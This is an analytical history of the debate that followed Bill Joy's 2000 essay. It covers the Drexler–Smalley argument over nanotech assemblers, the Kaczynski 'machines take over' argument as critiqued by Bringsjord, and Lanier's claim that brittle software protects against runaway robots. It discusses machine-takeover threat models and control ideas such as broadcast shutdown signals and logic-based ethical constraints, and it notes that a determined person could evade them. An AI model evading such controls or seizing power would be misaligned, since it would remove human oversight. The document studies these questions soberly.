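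Smalley then argued that the robot could not do its job at all. When two molecules react, neighboring atoms also affect the atoms whose bonds are changing, so perhaps a dozen atoms are involved in all. To control the reaction completely, the robot would have to control every one of them, which would require many fingers in a space about a nanometer across. The fingers are made of atoms too, so they cannot be made thin enough to fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that a finger that can pick up an atom also bonds to it, and may not be able to release it in the right place.

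Drexler and several colleagues, including Merkle, answered that nobody had proposed the machine Smalley refuted. They said an assembler would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot in the right orientation and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction, so it would not need to hold each atom separately. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by joining amino acids in a set order, without fingers of the kind Smalley described. There was also some laboratory evidence against sticky fingers. In 1999 two researchers at Cornell had used the tip of a microscope to pick up a single carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom, though only in a vacuum at a very low temperature.

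Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he asked what it could make, since enzymes and ribosomes work in water and living things do not build with steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler replied that his machines would work without any liquid, moving molecules mechanically as a factory moves parts. Smalley thought this kind of chemistry was imaginary.

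Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but Smalley's question about water was harder to answer and matters more for Joy's fear. Cells prove only that molecular machinery much like a cell can copy itself, and such machinery would have to compete with bacteria that have been evolving for billions of years. Gray goo needs replicators much tougher than bacteria, built from materials that living things do not use, and nobody had shown that these were possible. One could therefore be more confident that an assembler would work if it resembled a cell, but there was then less reason to expect it to overrun the world.

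In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told a congressional committee in 2003 that the consensus was that nanoscale assembly was feasible, with its most dramatic uses a couple of decades away. There was no such consensus, since a Nobel laureate in chemistry was publicly arguing that it was not feasible.

In 2004 Drexler played down the danger he had made famous. He and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturing did not require free-roaming replicators, and that a desktop factory of fixed machinery would be more efficient and could no more run wild than a printer could. If they were right, gray goo was very unlikely to happen by accident, because someone would have to build it deliberately. This only partly answers Joy, who worried about malice as well as accidents.

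### Robots without a social life

Brown and Duguid discussed two kinds of robot. The first was the software "bot", which searched or negotiated on the internet for its owner. Some enthusiasts described bots as a form of intelligent life that might replace people. Brown and Duguid pointed out that bots were useful because they were so unlike people. Bots gathered and sorted data well but were often inept at anything that took judgment, taste or initiative. A better bot would therefore complement people better, without necessarily being more human. Brown and Duguid did expect legal trouble over who was responsible when a bot acting on its own caused damage.

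Physical robots had further to go. Brown and Duguid wrote that talking machines were designed to avoid the full complexity of human language, and that robots could not learn "in any significant way". Toyota, which had invested heavily in robots, was reportedly thinking of putting people back on many of its production lines. Computers could beat the world chess champion, but Brown and Duguid thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. According to MIT News, the robots of the day could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and had less dexterity than a one-year-old.

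This was a fair description of machines in 2000 but a weaker forecast, because it gave no reason why machines would stay that way. Programs trained on data have since overturned most of what Brown and Duguid wrote about learning and language.

They did offer one reason to expect the gap to last. They argued that people learn to speak, think and use judgment by living among other people, and robots have no social life. They joked that artificial creatures would be more of a metaphor for society than a threat to it until they could join a union, survive a committee meeting or pass a law. The serious point is that groups of people can do things that no individual can, including defending themselves. But this argument only rules out robots that would conquer humanity as a rival society. In the Kaczynski passage that had impressed Joy, people drift into dependence on machines, which could happen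 without the machines organizing into a society.

Brown and Duguid had "even graver doubts" about the step from an intelligent robot to a robot species. In August 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University reported in *Nature* that a computer had designed small crawling robots by simulated evolution and a 3D printer had made their bodies. People only had to add the motors, but the robots had no part in making other robots. A robot that could copy itself would have to make its own motors, chips and batteries, or control the factories and mines that supply them.

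Brown and Duguid drew expert support from Humanoids 2000, a conference held at MIT that September. The organizers had asked specialists to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings", and the collective answer was zero.

A zero was the lowest answer on the six-point scale, so it could mean anything from "impossible" to "too unlikely to worry about". The experts built humanoid robots for a living, which gave them firsthand knowledge of how badly the machines worked and an interest in calming the public.

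Some of them may also have chosen zero for an unexpected reason. Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, gave the conference's opening talk (MIT News, *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future*, 2000). The same year, in *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) wrote that robots would never take over from people, because by then no purely biological people would be left to take over from. Someone with this view could honestly answer zero and still expect the human species as it now exists to end. One of Joy's fears was that people would gradually become robots in this way.

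### Bringsjord on Joy's logic

In 2007 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who builds AI systems at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, instead examined Joy's reasoning. He accepted that the future might be dark, but thought nobody could know this from what Joy had written about robots.

Much of Joy's case rested on Kaczynski's passage, which Bringsjord had quoted in full in a 2006 draft of an article on AI for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

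1. Suppose that scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can.
2. Then either the machines will make all their own decisions, or people will keep control of them.
3. If the machines decide, people might come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide.
4. If people keep control, a small elite will hold it, and the elite may kill everyone else or keep them as something like domestic animals.
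5. So humanity faces a terrible future either way.

The published version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, which Bringsjord co-wrote, calls this pattern of argument "flatly invalid", meaning that its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. Steps 3 and 4 are about what *might* happen, but step 5 is about what *will*. Kaczynski admits that the elite might instead be kind, although he thinks people would be miserable even then. He also writes that if the machines make the decisions, nobody can guess the results, which would mean that nobody can predict they will be bad.

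Weakening the conclusion to "humanity *could* face a terrible future" repairs the argument. Joy may not have needed more than that, since people take precautions against fires that will probably never happen. But the weaker conclusion supports only a less drastic remedy than giving up whole fields of research. To justify that, Joy had to show that the danger was reasonably likely, and the passage from Kaczynski does not help show this.

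Bringsjord also doubted step 1, the supposition on which everything else depends. He rejected computationalism, the theory that human minds are essentially computer programs, and complained that Joy and Moravec had assumed it when they wrote about people moving their minds into robot bodies. He asked readers whether they would transfer their own minds this way. He conceded that someone facing certain death in an hour might try it, but that is a different question. A person who declines is presumably not sure that whoever woke up in the robot would be the same person.

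Bringsjord also had a new argument against computationalism. If the theory were true, he reasoned, the world's best researchers, who had been trying since 1950, would build a machine with human mental powers within some number of years. He thought 50 years was long enough, and no machine could yet hold a conversation as well as a bright toddler, so he concluded that the theory was false. The logic is valid, but nothing supports the figure of 50. Brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and there was no particular reason to expect engineers to match them by 2000. Within two decades machines could converse much better than a toddler, which undermined the argument, but Bringsjord had said that his case against Joy did not depend on it.

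Bringsjord used a robot called PERI to argue that machines have no will of their own. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes how PERI held a ball that represented the Earth and could either keep holding it or drop it. Its choice followed from rules that people had written. Adding a random element would make the robot less predictable, but its choice would then depend on chance rather than on a will of its own. The philosopher John Sullins objected that upbringing and culture "program" people too, so by this standard people would not be moral agents either. Simon defends Bringsjord by arguing that nobody picks a child's genes one by one, the way a programmer picks a robot's functions.

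The outcome of that debate has little bearing on Joy's fear, because if PERI drops the ball, it falls whether or not PERI was free. Bringsjord's own article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same point against John Searle, who argued in 2014 that there was no need to fear a malicious machine, because a machine without consciousness could have no real malice. The article replies that a powerful machine that "decides" to kill is just as deadly without any feelings about it.

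In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) also proposed a way to keep robots safe. They named Joy as the leading pessimist on the subject and called themselves optimists. Under their proposal, people would choose an ethical code and translate it into deontic logic, a formal language for stating what is permitted, forbidden or required. The robot could then perform an action only if it could prove that the code permitted it.

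This is a more useful answer to Joy than the argument about free will, because it would restrain a robot whatever was going on inside it. But the proof depends on the robot describing its surroundings correctly. A robot that mistakes a child for a cardboard box could prove that it is allowed to drive over the child. The method also doesn't stop people from building robots without such limits, and Bringsjord agreed that these people were the real problem. He concluded that we should fear what some of us may do with robots more than the robots themselves. Joy also feared what people might do, and had warned about the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

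### Malthus and runaway copying

Brown and Duguid answered Joy's fear of runaway self-replication by pointing out that people had earlier had a similar fear about human population growth.

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, while the food supply can grow in that time only by a fixed amount, taken here as equal to the starting supply. Over two centuries, or eight such periods, the population would grow to 2^8, or 256, times its original size, and the food supply to only nine times. The world's population actually grew about sixfold in the two centuries after he wrote, doubling roughly every 77 years. Brown and Duguid attributed the failure of Malthus's forecast to great improvements in farming and to the move to cities, where people wanted smaller families.

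The second explanation matters more. Malthus's forecast failed because the population did not keep doubling, not because of his estimate of the food supply. On his own figures, a ninefold increase in food would have fed a sixfold increase in people with plenty left over.

Brown and Duguid were also a little unfair to Malthus. They wrote that he had extrapolated a population 256 times larger by 2000, but he gave that figure as what would happen if nothing limited growth, and he argued that hunger, disease and late marriage would limit it. So he already believed what Brown and Duguid wanted to teach Joy, that anything that reproduces depends on its surroundings. His mistake was to think that only hardship would make people have fewer children. By that reasoning, the poorest countries should have the smallest families, and Brown and Duguid noted that roughly the opposite is true.

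This makes Malthus a poor guide to gray goo. Human population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children. Bacteria and nanomachines don't choose how much to reproduce; they copy themselves until they run out of food or something kills them. Brown and Duguid mention in a note that the population of the United States grew 55-fold over the same two centuries. That is nearly six doublings, or one about every 35 years, not so far from Malthus's 25. Immigration and the seizure of new territory account for much of this growth, but it suggests that a population can grow rapidly for a long time when there is plenty of room.

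### What a replicator needs

Brown and Duguid's better argument drew on ecology and Ralph Merkle. Merkle had pointed out that artificial systems able to copy themselves "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". Designing a machine that can copy itself on a laboratory bench, with purified ingredients, is already hard. To copy itself in a field or a river, the machine would need something like the adaptability that living things acquired over hundreds of millions of years. Brown and Duguid concluded that the first artificial replicators would be weak, and that people could control them by controlling what they depended on.

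Merkle had suggested ways to keep replicators under control. Designers could make a replicator need an ingredient that does not occur in nature, or have it receive its instructions by broadcast from a central computer, so that it would stop when the broadcast stopped. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, wrote guidelines against building replicators that could survive in the wild. These precautions are sensible, but a designer with bad intentions could leave them out. Kurzweil thought that a determined person could get around the broadcast system, and he worried more about deliberate attacks than about accidents.

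Brown and Duguid's example of a living thing that did get out of control was *Caulerpa taxifolia*, an aquarium seaweed that had escaped through outlet pipes and was spreading over the sea floor off France and California. They argued that its spread still depended on a suitable habitat with no predators, and that the other seaweeds it was smothering could not organize against it. People, by contrast, have organized against disease with handwashing, burial rules, sanitary codes and the tracking of infections. Brown and Duguid admitted that such measures can also do harm, as DDT did when it killed other species along with malarial mosquitoes.

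They added that natural selection works against very deadly viruses, because a virus that kills its host too quickly destroys the place where it reproduces. This is true over the long run, but a virus can kill many hosts before it becomes milder. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years, consistent with the theory, but by then hundreds of millions of rabbits were dead. Someone who releases a virus as a weapon may also not care whether it lasts.

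In *The American Spectator* in 2001, George Gilder and Richard Vigilante went further than Brown and Duguid, attacking Joy's call for relinquishment and doubting that the dangers he described were feasible at all. Gilder was the technology writer whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together in 1998. Kurzweil again defended Joy on feasibility. He argued that self-replicating nanomachines might be decades away, but that the means to engineer a dangerous pathogen already existed in advanced laboratories and would soon be available in ordinary college laboratories.

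Kurzweil's reply shows the weak point in the argument that self-replicators depend on special environments. A robot species would need mines and chip factories, and an artificial nanomachine might need purified ingredients, so people could cut off access to them. But a human pathogen needs only people, and smallpox and influenza had spread around the world without anyone building a special environment for them.

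Two experiments made the point harder to dismiss. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that adding one gene to mousepox had made it far deadlier. The altered virus killed mice naturally resistant to the disease and some that had been vaccinated. The next year a group at Stony Brook, in New York, announced that it had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by mail. Neither result meant that anyone could do the same at home, since both groups were experienced virologists and the Stony Brook work took about three years.

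Brown and Duguid conceded that people might do "savage things" with the new technologies. But they thought that destroying society as a whole was a different matter, and that the gap between the current threat and that outcome might be more like the gap between a million and infinity than the gap between one and a million. They may well have been right that no plague would kill everyone, because some people live in remote places, some are resistant, and survivors can isolate themselves. But a disease that killed one person in ten would have killed about 600 million people in 2000, many more than died in the two world wars combined.

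## 2000: The argument that software is too brittle for runaway robots

Programmers had been complaining about software for decades before Joy's essay. In October 1968, at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, about 50 specialists discussed why big programs arrived late, cost more than planned and often did not work, a problem some of them called the "software crisis". The best-known example was the operating system for IBM's 360 computers. An IBM programmer told a follow-up conference in 1969 that each release contained about 1,000 errors, a number that seemed to stay the same. In 1972 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed more powerful computers, because nobody had attempted such large programs on weak ones.

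Fred Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks) had managed the IBM project. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he predicted that no single invention would make programming ten times as productive, reliable or simple within a decade. Under Moore's law, computing would become about 100 times cheaper over the same period. Brooks separated accidental difficulties, which come from programmers' tools, from essential ones, which come from the problem itself. A clumsy programming language is an accidental difficulty. The tax rules, union contracts and special cases that a payroll program has to handle are essential difficulties, because a better language does not remove them. Eliminating every accidental difficulty would increase output tenfold only if those difficulties took up nine-tenths of programmers' time, and Brooks thought programmers had already got rid of the worst ones.

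Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss designer of the programming language Pascal, thought programmers had caused much of the trouble themselves. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) he repeated a colleague's observation that software was slowing down faster than hardware was speeding up. Around 1970 a text editor could run in about 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 editors needed about 100 times as much and were no faster. Wirth blamed companies that added every feature a customer might want and rushed to release the result. He and a colleague had written a compact operating system, Oberon, to show that programmers could do better.

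The prospect of Joy's robots depends partly on whether Brooks or Wirth was closer to the truth. If software is difficult because the problems themselves are difficult, neither faster computers nor good intentions will remove the difficulty. If the difficulty comes from bad habits, programmers could drop them, and bad software would no longer keep fast hardware from producing intelligent machines.

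### Holland and Koza at Stanford

On April 1, 2000, as Joy's essay was coming out, he joined Kurzweil, Moravec and five others on a panel at Stanford University. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, puts the audience at 700 to 800. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized the panel and deliberately left out anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The skeptics on the panel therefore had no objection in principle to thinking machines, but they thought nobody knew how to make one.

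One of them was John Holland of the University of Michigan, who had invented genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding better solutions from the best of a random batch. Holland said software had not followed Moore's law. Kurzweil had told the audience that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked him why, he mentioned only better tools for programmers. In Brooks's terms, better tools remove accidental difficulties and leave the essential ones. Holland also compared AI with fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without getting far. He thought both fields lacked a good enough theory.

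Holland used the board game Go to show how a search can become too large for the hardware. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and there are about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, against about 35 in chess. To look two moves ahead, a program that tries everything must examine 35 × 35 sequences in chess and 250 × 250 in Go. To look ten moves ahead, it must examine 35^10 (about 2.8 × 10^15) in chess and 250^10 (about 9.5 × 10^23) in Go, which is about 350 million times as many. If computing power doubles every 18 months, hardware will take about 43 years to make up that difference, and another 12 years for each further move in Go.

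Real programs do better than this by using alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut that skips lines of play a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, it reduces the number of sequences to roughly its square root, which would cut the 43 years to 21 and the 12 years to six. But a program that stops after ten moves also has to judge who is ahead. Counting the pieces is a rough guide in chess but almost useless in Go.

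People play Go well without examining billions of sequences, so the arithmetic shows that exhaustive search is a bad way to play, not that playing well takes an enormous computer. Holland drew much the same conclusion. In a 2006 conversation with Husbands, in *An Interview with John Holland*, he recalled learning the game in the mid-1950s from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and playing it with Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was one of the first programs to learn. Holland had expected Samuel's approach to bring tremendous advances within a decade or two. Fifty years later there was still no decent Go program, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion without recognizing patterns. Holland thought such problems needed something like the human ability to recognize patterns and learn from them, and that AI had lost time by neglecting learning. A program that learned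 Go beat one of the world's best players in 2016, which showed he was right about the method.

John Koza objected that intelligence would take far more computing than people supposed. Koza had invented genetic programming, which applies Holland's idea to whole programs. A computer generates programs at random, keeps the ones that work best and recombines their parts. He said that evolving a program for a tiny piece of human thinking or perception, perhaps a second's worth of brain activity, took about 10^15 operations, or nearly four months at 100 million operations a second.

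Koza's figure lies between Moravec's estimate of what the brain does in a second, 10^14, and Kurzweil's, 2 × 10^16, but it measures something different. Koza counted the computation needed to find a program, while Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run one. A computer has to find a program only once, after which anybody can copy it. But a mind has many abilities, and Koza's figure covered only part of one.

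Koza's objection, unlike Holland's, gets weaker as computers get faster. Within days of the symposium, Billy Brown wrote in a mailing-list message, quoted in Bradbury's *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000), that a machine capable of 10^15 operations a second was already under construction for about $100 million. He expected AI researchers to be able to afford that much power in about a decade. Progress was slower than he expected, as the first supercomputer to reach that speed, IBM's Roadrunner, did so in 2008, but a delay of a few years would not have eased Joy's concerns.

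Genetic programming kept producing useful results of a limited kind. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) counted at least 76 that could compete with human work, including antennas, electrical circuits and lens systems. A computer can simulate and score an antenna without help, but nobody had an equally simple way to score common sense.

### Dertouzos on faster chips

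Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued in his September column for MIT Technology Review, *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter," he wrote. This is a little unfair, since speed helps a great deal once somebody has a method that can use it, as Deep Blue had. His more serious point was that he saw no technology on the horizon that would make computers intelligent.

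Dertouzos could judge the state of the technology from his own laboratory, where systems understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only while the speaker kept to a subject such as the weather or airline bookings. When Kurzweil offered a translation program as evidence that machines were getting smarter, Dertouzos replied that imitating a tiny part of human behavior was not intelligence, which required common sense. In their published exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he also argued that exponential growth did not extend to the people who use the machines. He asked whether word processors had helped anyone write better than Socrates, although Socrates left no writings.

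Dertouzos opposed relinquishment because he thought nobody could foresee what a technology would lead to. For example, the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, began as a way for the Defense Department's contractors to share expensive computers. He wanted to wait and see whether the dangers had "more than our imagination" behind them. But if nobody can foresee where research leads, nobody can be confident that it leads somewhere safe. Dertouzos admitted as much when he wrote that there was no basis for saying either that machine intelligence would come or that it would not. Waiting is reasonable when mistakes are reversible, but Joy argued that the first mistake with self-replication might be irreversible.

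Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through the ages. That may be true, but Joy never claimed that evil people were becoming more common, and the argument leaves out how much harm each of them can do.

### Lanier's half a manifesto

Lanier (2000) made the software argument most fully in *One Half a Manifesto*. The website *Edge* published the essay in September 2000, and *Wired* ran a version in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*. Lanier was then lead scientist of a project to build virtual reality into the internet. Cave's *Artificial Stupidity* described him as soured on his own futuristic visions, but Lanier wrote that he was more delighted than ever to be working in computer science. He called the essay half a manifesto because a whole one would also have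 described the computer culture he liked.

Lanier was attacking a set of beliefs that he called cybernetic totalism. In brief, they were:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is either unreal or unimportant.
4. Evolution as Darwin described it, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
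5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier did not think everyone who held some of these beliefs held all of them. He couldn't imagine the biologist Richard Dawkins or the philosopher Daniel Dennett speculating about nanorobots taking over the planet, although he thought the forecasts of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler followed from the way Dawkins and Dennett saw the world. He looked for a flaw in the reasoning that led from that worldview to the forecasts, and his main candidate was that the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones. He asked readers to judge this point separately from his philosophy.

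In The American Prospect, Harvey Blume complained that respondents had argued over practical matters and ignored Lanier's deeper objection to any theory that claims to explain everything. But the practical matters are the ones that bear on Joy's forecast, because a robot could be dangerous whether or not it had experiences, and whether or not Darwin's theory explains music.

Lanier wrote that real computers fail for reasons people can't always analyze and resist attempts to improve them, unlike the ideal computer of theory, which has all the memory it needs, never breaks down and does exactly what its program specifies. Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts depended on computers that could design better computers, which would then design better ones still. People would have to write the software that started this process, and Lanier saw no evidence that they could. He also doubted that software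 would evolve by itself. More than ten years of work on evolving software, in which he had taken part, had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general.

### What a faster machine buys

Like Joy, Lanier expected a computer a million times as fast as his own to be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he denied that this would be enough for runaway robots, because people give more powerful computers larger problems, and a problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve.

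How much this matters depends on the algorithm, the step-by-step method a program follows. Suppose an old computer has time for a million steps and a new one, 1,000 times as fast, has time for a billion. Under Moore's law, that speedup takes about 15 years. The table shows how many items each computer can handle.

| Steps needed for n items | Example | Old computer | New computer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
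| n | Find the largest number in a list | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| n × log₂ n | Sort a list | 63,000 | 40 million | About 630 times |
| n² | Compare every file with every other | 1,000 | 31,600 | About 32 times |
| 2^n | Try every combination of yes-or-no choices | 20 | 30 | 10 more items |

For the problem that needs 2^n steps, each doubling of speed lets the computer handle one more item, so 15 years of progress raise the number it can handle from 20 to 30. Joy's millionfold improvement would raise it from 20 to 40.

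Lanier wrote that surprisingly few essential algorithms scale linearly, as the search for the largest number does. This is true but a little misleading, because sorting comes close and a great deal of everyday computing depends on it. The growth of 2^n is also less of a barrier than it looks, because it usually describes the worst case, in which a program must find the perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is one such problem, with far too many possible routes to check one by one. Yet in 1998 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 13,509 American towns and cities, using a method that ruled out most routes without examining them. Delivery planners settle for a route that is nearly the shortest. Human brains are subject to the same mathematics as computers and manage by making good guesses. The scaling argument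 would stop Joy's robots only if they needed perfect answers to problems that people handle with imperfect ones.

Lanier's example was a program on his laptop that indexed his files so that he could search them by content. In about 1990 it took an hour to run. Ten years later his laptop was much faster in every way, but the program had to run overnight.

Lanier pointed out that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, an explanation that has little to do with algorithms. If his new disk held 300 times as much as the old one and the laptop could read it 25 times as fast, reading the whole disk would take 12 times as long, however fast the processor was. He compared this sort of bottleneck to a traffic jam on a badly designed road.

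Bottlenecks are a reason to distrust forecasts based on processor speed alone. Still, on those figures the program indexed 300 times as much material in 12 times the time, so indexing did get faster. Programmers could also shorten the wait by indexing only new or changed files, since most files don't change from one day to the next. Apple's computers worked this way from 2005.

### Brittleness and lock-in

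Lanier blamed bad software mainly on what he called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." An overloaded shelf sags before it collapses, which gives its owner some warning, but a program often works perfectly until something happens that its programmers did not plan for, and then fails outright.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch in June 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, which kept running a calculation that the Ariane 5 did not need after liftoff. A number in that calculation, related to the rocket's horizontal speed, grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer was running the same program and had just failed in the same way.

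Lanier joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity just as superintelligent robots were about to consume it, and that the robots would then beg people to reboot them. The failure of the Ariane rocket's twin computers partly supports his point, since robots that share a program may also all fail together. But the Ariane failure also shows that a software crash is not always safe.

Bad programming can even make a runaway program worse. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. He seems to have wanted it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself onto computers that already had it, and the extra copies slowed thousands of them to a halt. Morris's program was short, and a robot that could build other robots would need vastly more software. Brittleness probably protects better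 against complicated dangers than against simple ones.

Brittleness also makes software hard to change, because a small change to one part can break another. Programmers therefore leave old code in place and build on top of it, a pattern known as lock-in. As a program grows, more of it is legacy code, and people spend more time fixing small incompatibilities between pieces that different teams wrote for different purposes. Lanier had hated the Unix operating system in the 1970s, and he was dismayed that the great hope of 2000 was Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name.

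Competition makes lock-in worse. Making life easier for future programmers takes time, and Lanier argued that Moore's law left less and less of it, because each new generation of chips put companies under pressure to release new versions. The Y2K problem came from a similar choice. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory when it was expensive, and left the repairs to somebody else. Lanier returned to the subject in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). In an introduction to an excerpt, *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, the editors credit the book with explaining why decades-old programming decisions still determine the structure of the internet.

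Holland also used the word "brittle", but he applied it more narrowly, to expert systems, which are programs that follow rules taken down from human specialists. He thought they were brittle because people had tried to put in all the knowledge by hand. Around 1990 this failure led researchers to look for alternatives and made his own methods popular. If Holland was right, brittleness comes from one way of making software. Lanier treated it as a feature of nearly all software, and dismissed "intelligent agents" as the latest marketing name for the same mistake that had produced expert systems. His only comment on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, was that he doubted faster hardware would make them do anything remarkable.

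### Fast layers and slow layers

Some of Lanier's colleagues thought software could overcome lock-in if a neural network running on an old operating system such as Linux grew until it had a moment of insight and rewrote that system, which they believed might happen. In their view, this required only one layer of software that could change quickly, along with the growth in computing power expected from Moore's law.

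Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that can change quickly cannot change much. Germs evolve resistance to a new drug within years but would take an immensely long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could quickly write a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like other quickly written applets. He suggested that the slow layers, such as an operating system or an animal's basic body plan, protect the fast ones and limit what they can become. He wrote that nature seemed to have a software crisis too. Evolution had remained slow for billions of years, perhaps because most changes to something very complicated make it stop working.

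People are a counterexample to this idea. Human genes have changed little in the past 10,000 years, while human culture, which builds on them, has gone from the first farms to computers. A neural network might likewise become very capable without changing the operating system it runs on, just as a novelist can write a great book in Microsoft Word without fixing Word's bugs.

Lanier wrote cautiously that the limit on fast layers "might be" inherent, and that the comparison with evolution offered "at least some metaphorical support" for the view that software is unwieldy by nature rather than because of human error. He thought that if the forecasts of Kurzweil and the others had any credibility, no question about the future of mankind was more important than which view was right. Lanier did not settle this question, which is close to the one on which Brooks and Wirth had differed. His list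 of causes included some that Brooks would have called essential and others, such as rushed releases, that Wirth would have called bad habits.

Lanier was less careful when he turned to forecasting. He wrote that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the past half century of software was any guide to the next. He was extrapolating from the little improvement he saw in software, much as Kurzweil had extrapolated from the steady improvement of hardware. He did allow for an exception, saying only that Moore's law could not overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". But he did not say how likely such achievements were, which weakens his forecast.

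### A planet of helpdesks

Lanier predicted that if software stayed mediocre, another 20 or 30 years of Moore's law would leave almost every living person maintaining computers. He called the result "a planet of helpdesks". He had argued elsewhere that this would be a good thing, since it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means.

Lanier saw an early version of this future in biotechnology. Companies and laboratories were building useful databases and modeling programs, but each required data in its own format, and no giant electronic brain was accumulating the world's biological knowledge. Sleep-deprived researchers had to move data from one program to another, and he expected them to go on doing so for decades.

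Lanier saw three likely futures for nanotechnology. Tiny robots might be everywhere but run old software such as Linux. They might evolve by themselves as slowly as living things do, and so accomplish little for millions of years. Or they might soon do new things but depend on people. Lanier could leave out the possibility that the robots would have good software of their own only because he had already concluded that nobody, human or machine, would write it.

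From this, Lanier concluded that the computer faults that drive people crazy are "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". He expected that programming DNA or molecules to do one complicated thing without side effects would remain slow and expensive. He thought the engineered plague Joy warned of would be expensive too, because its designer would need cheap, powerful software to predict what a change to a virus would do.

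That last step was the weakest, as the mousepox experiment showed within months. The researchers found the danger by accident, without any software that predicted a deadlier virus. Someone who wants to do harm can try things until one works, without needing nearly everything to work as a machine builder does.

The protection also depends on software staying bad, which is odd because Lanier spent much of the essay urging his colleagues to write better software and complaining that faith in AI encouraged them to tolerate the bad kind. If they had taken his advice, they would have given up the protection he described.

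Lanier had his own fear about the future he predicted, which was that a gulf would open between the very rich and everyone else. Computers were making markets more efficient, so people could make in months a fortune that had once taken decades, and they had the rest of their lives to add to it. The rich still had the same bodies as other people, but with the technology of the next 20 or 30 years they might buy longer lives for themselves and make their children genetically more intelligent, until rich and poor were practically different species.

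Lanier tied this fear to the quality of software as well. He expected near-immortality to be cheap if software got much better and expensive if it did not. An expensive treatment would cause less overcrowding, because fewer people would live on, but only the very rich could buy it. He found it ironic that the same software faults might both preserve the species and divide it.

Some biotechnology costs have not changed as he expected. Reading a person's complete DNA, a process that relies heavily on software, cost about $100 million in 2001 and a little over $1,000 by 2016, a faster fall than Moore's law would have produced. But redesigning DNA is much harder than reading it, and no treatment yet offers near-immortality.

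### Autonomy and responsibility

Lanier ended by arguing that whatever happened would be the doing of individual people, and that there was "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". He called treating technology as if it were autonomous the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy, and worried that people who believed in autonomous machines would stop making decisions, which would make the belief look true. Brown and Duguid, by contrast, hoped that people would heed Joy's warning and so prove it false.

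Lanier had been making this sort of argument for some years. His essay *Agents of Alienation* had called the idea of "intelligent agents" both wrong and evil. In the manifesto he applied the argument to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing took the computer's success to mean that it had become more like a person, but Lanier pointed out that the person might have become more like a computer. Americans, for example, borrowed money they did not need because a simple program would then give them a better credit rating. Lanier thought they were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart.

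The claim that people should answer for what their machines do is a moral one, and it does not depend on the claim about brittleness. Whether software can become reliable and intelligent is an engineering question, and events could prove Lanier wrong about it. A company that released a dangerous robot would be just as much to blame if programmers had learned to make software less brittle. People could also still use a crash as an excuse if software stayed brittle forever.

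Lanier blurred the difference between being responsible for something and controlling it when he wrote that in all three of his nanotechnology futures "humans will be in control". The owner of a dog that bites a child is responsible, but may not have been able to stop the dog. Joy could have agreed with Lanier about responsibility and still asked who would stop the robots.

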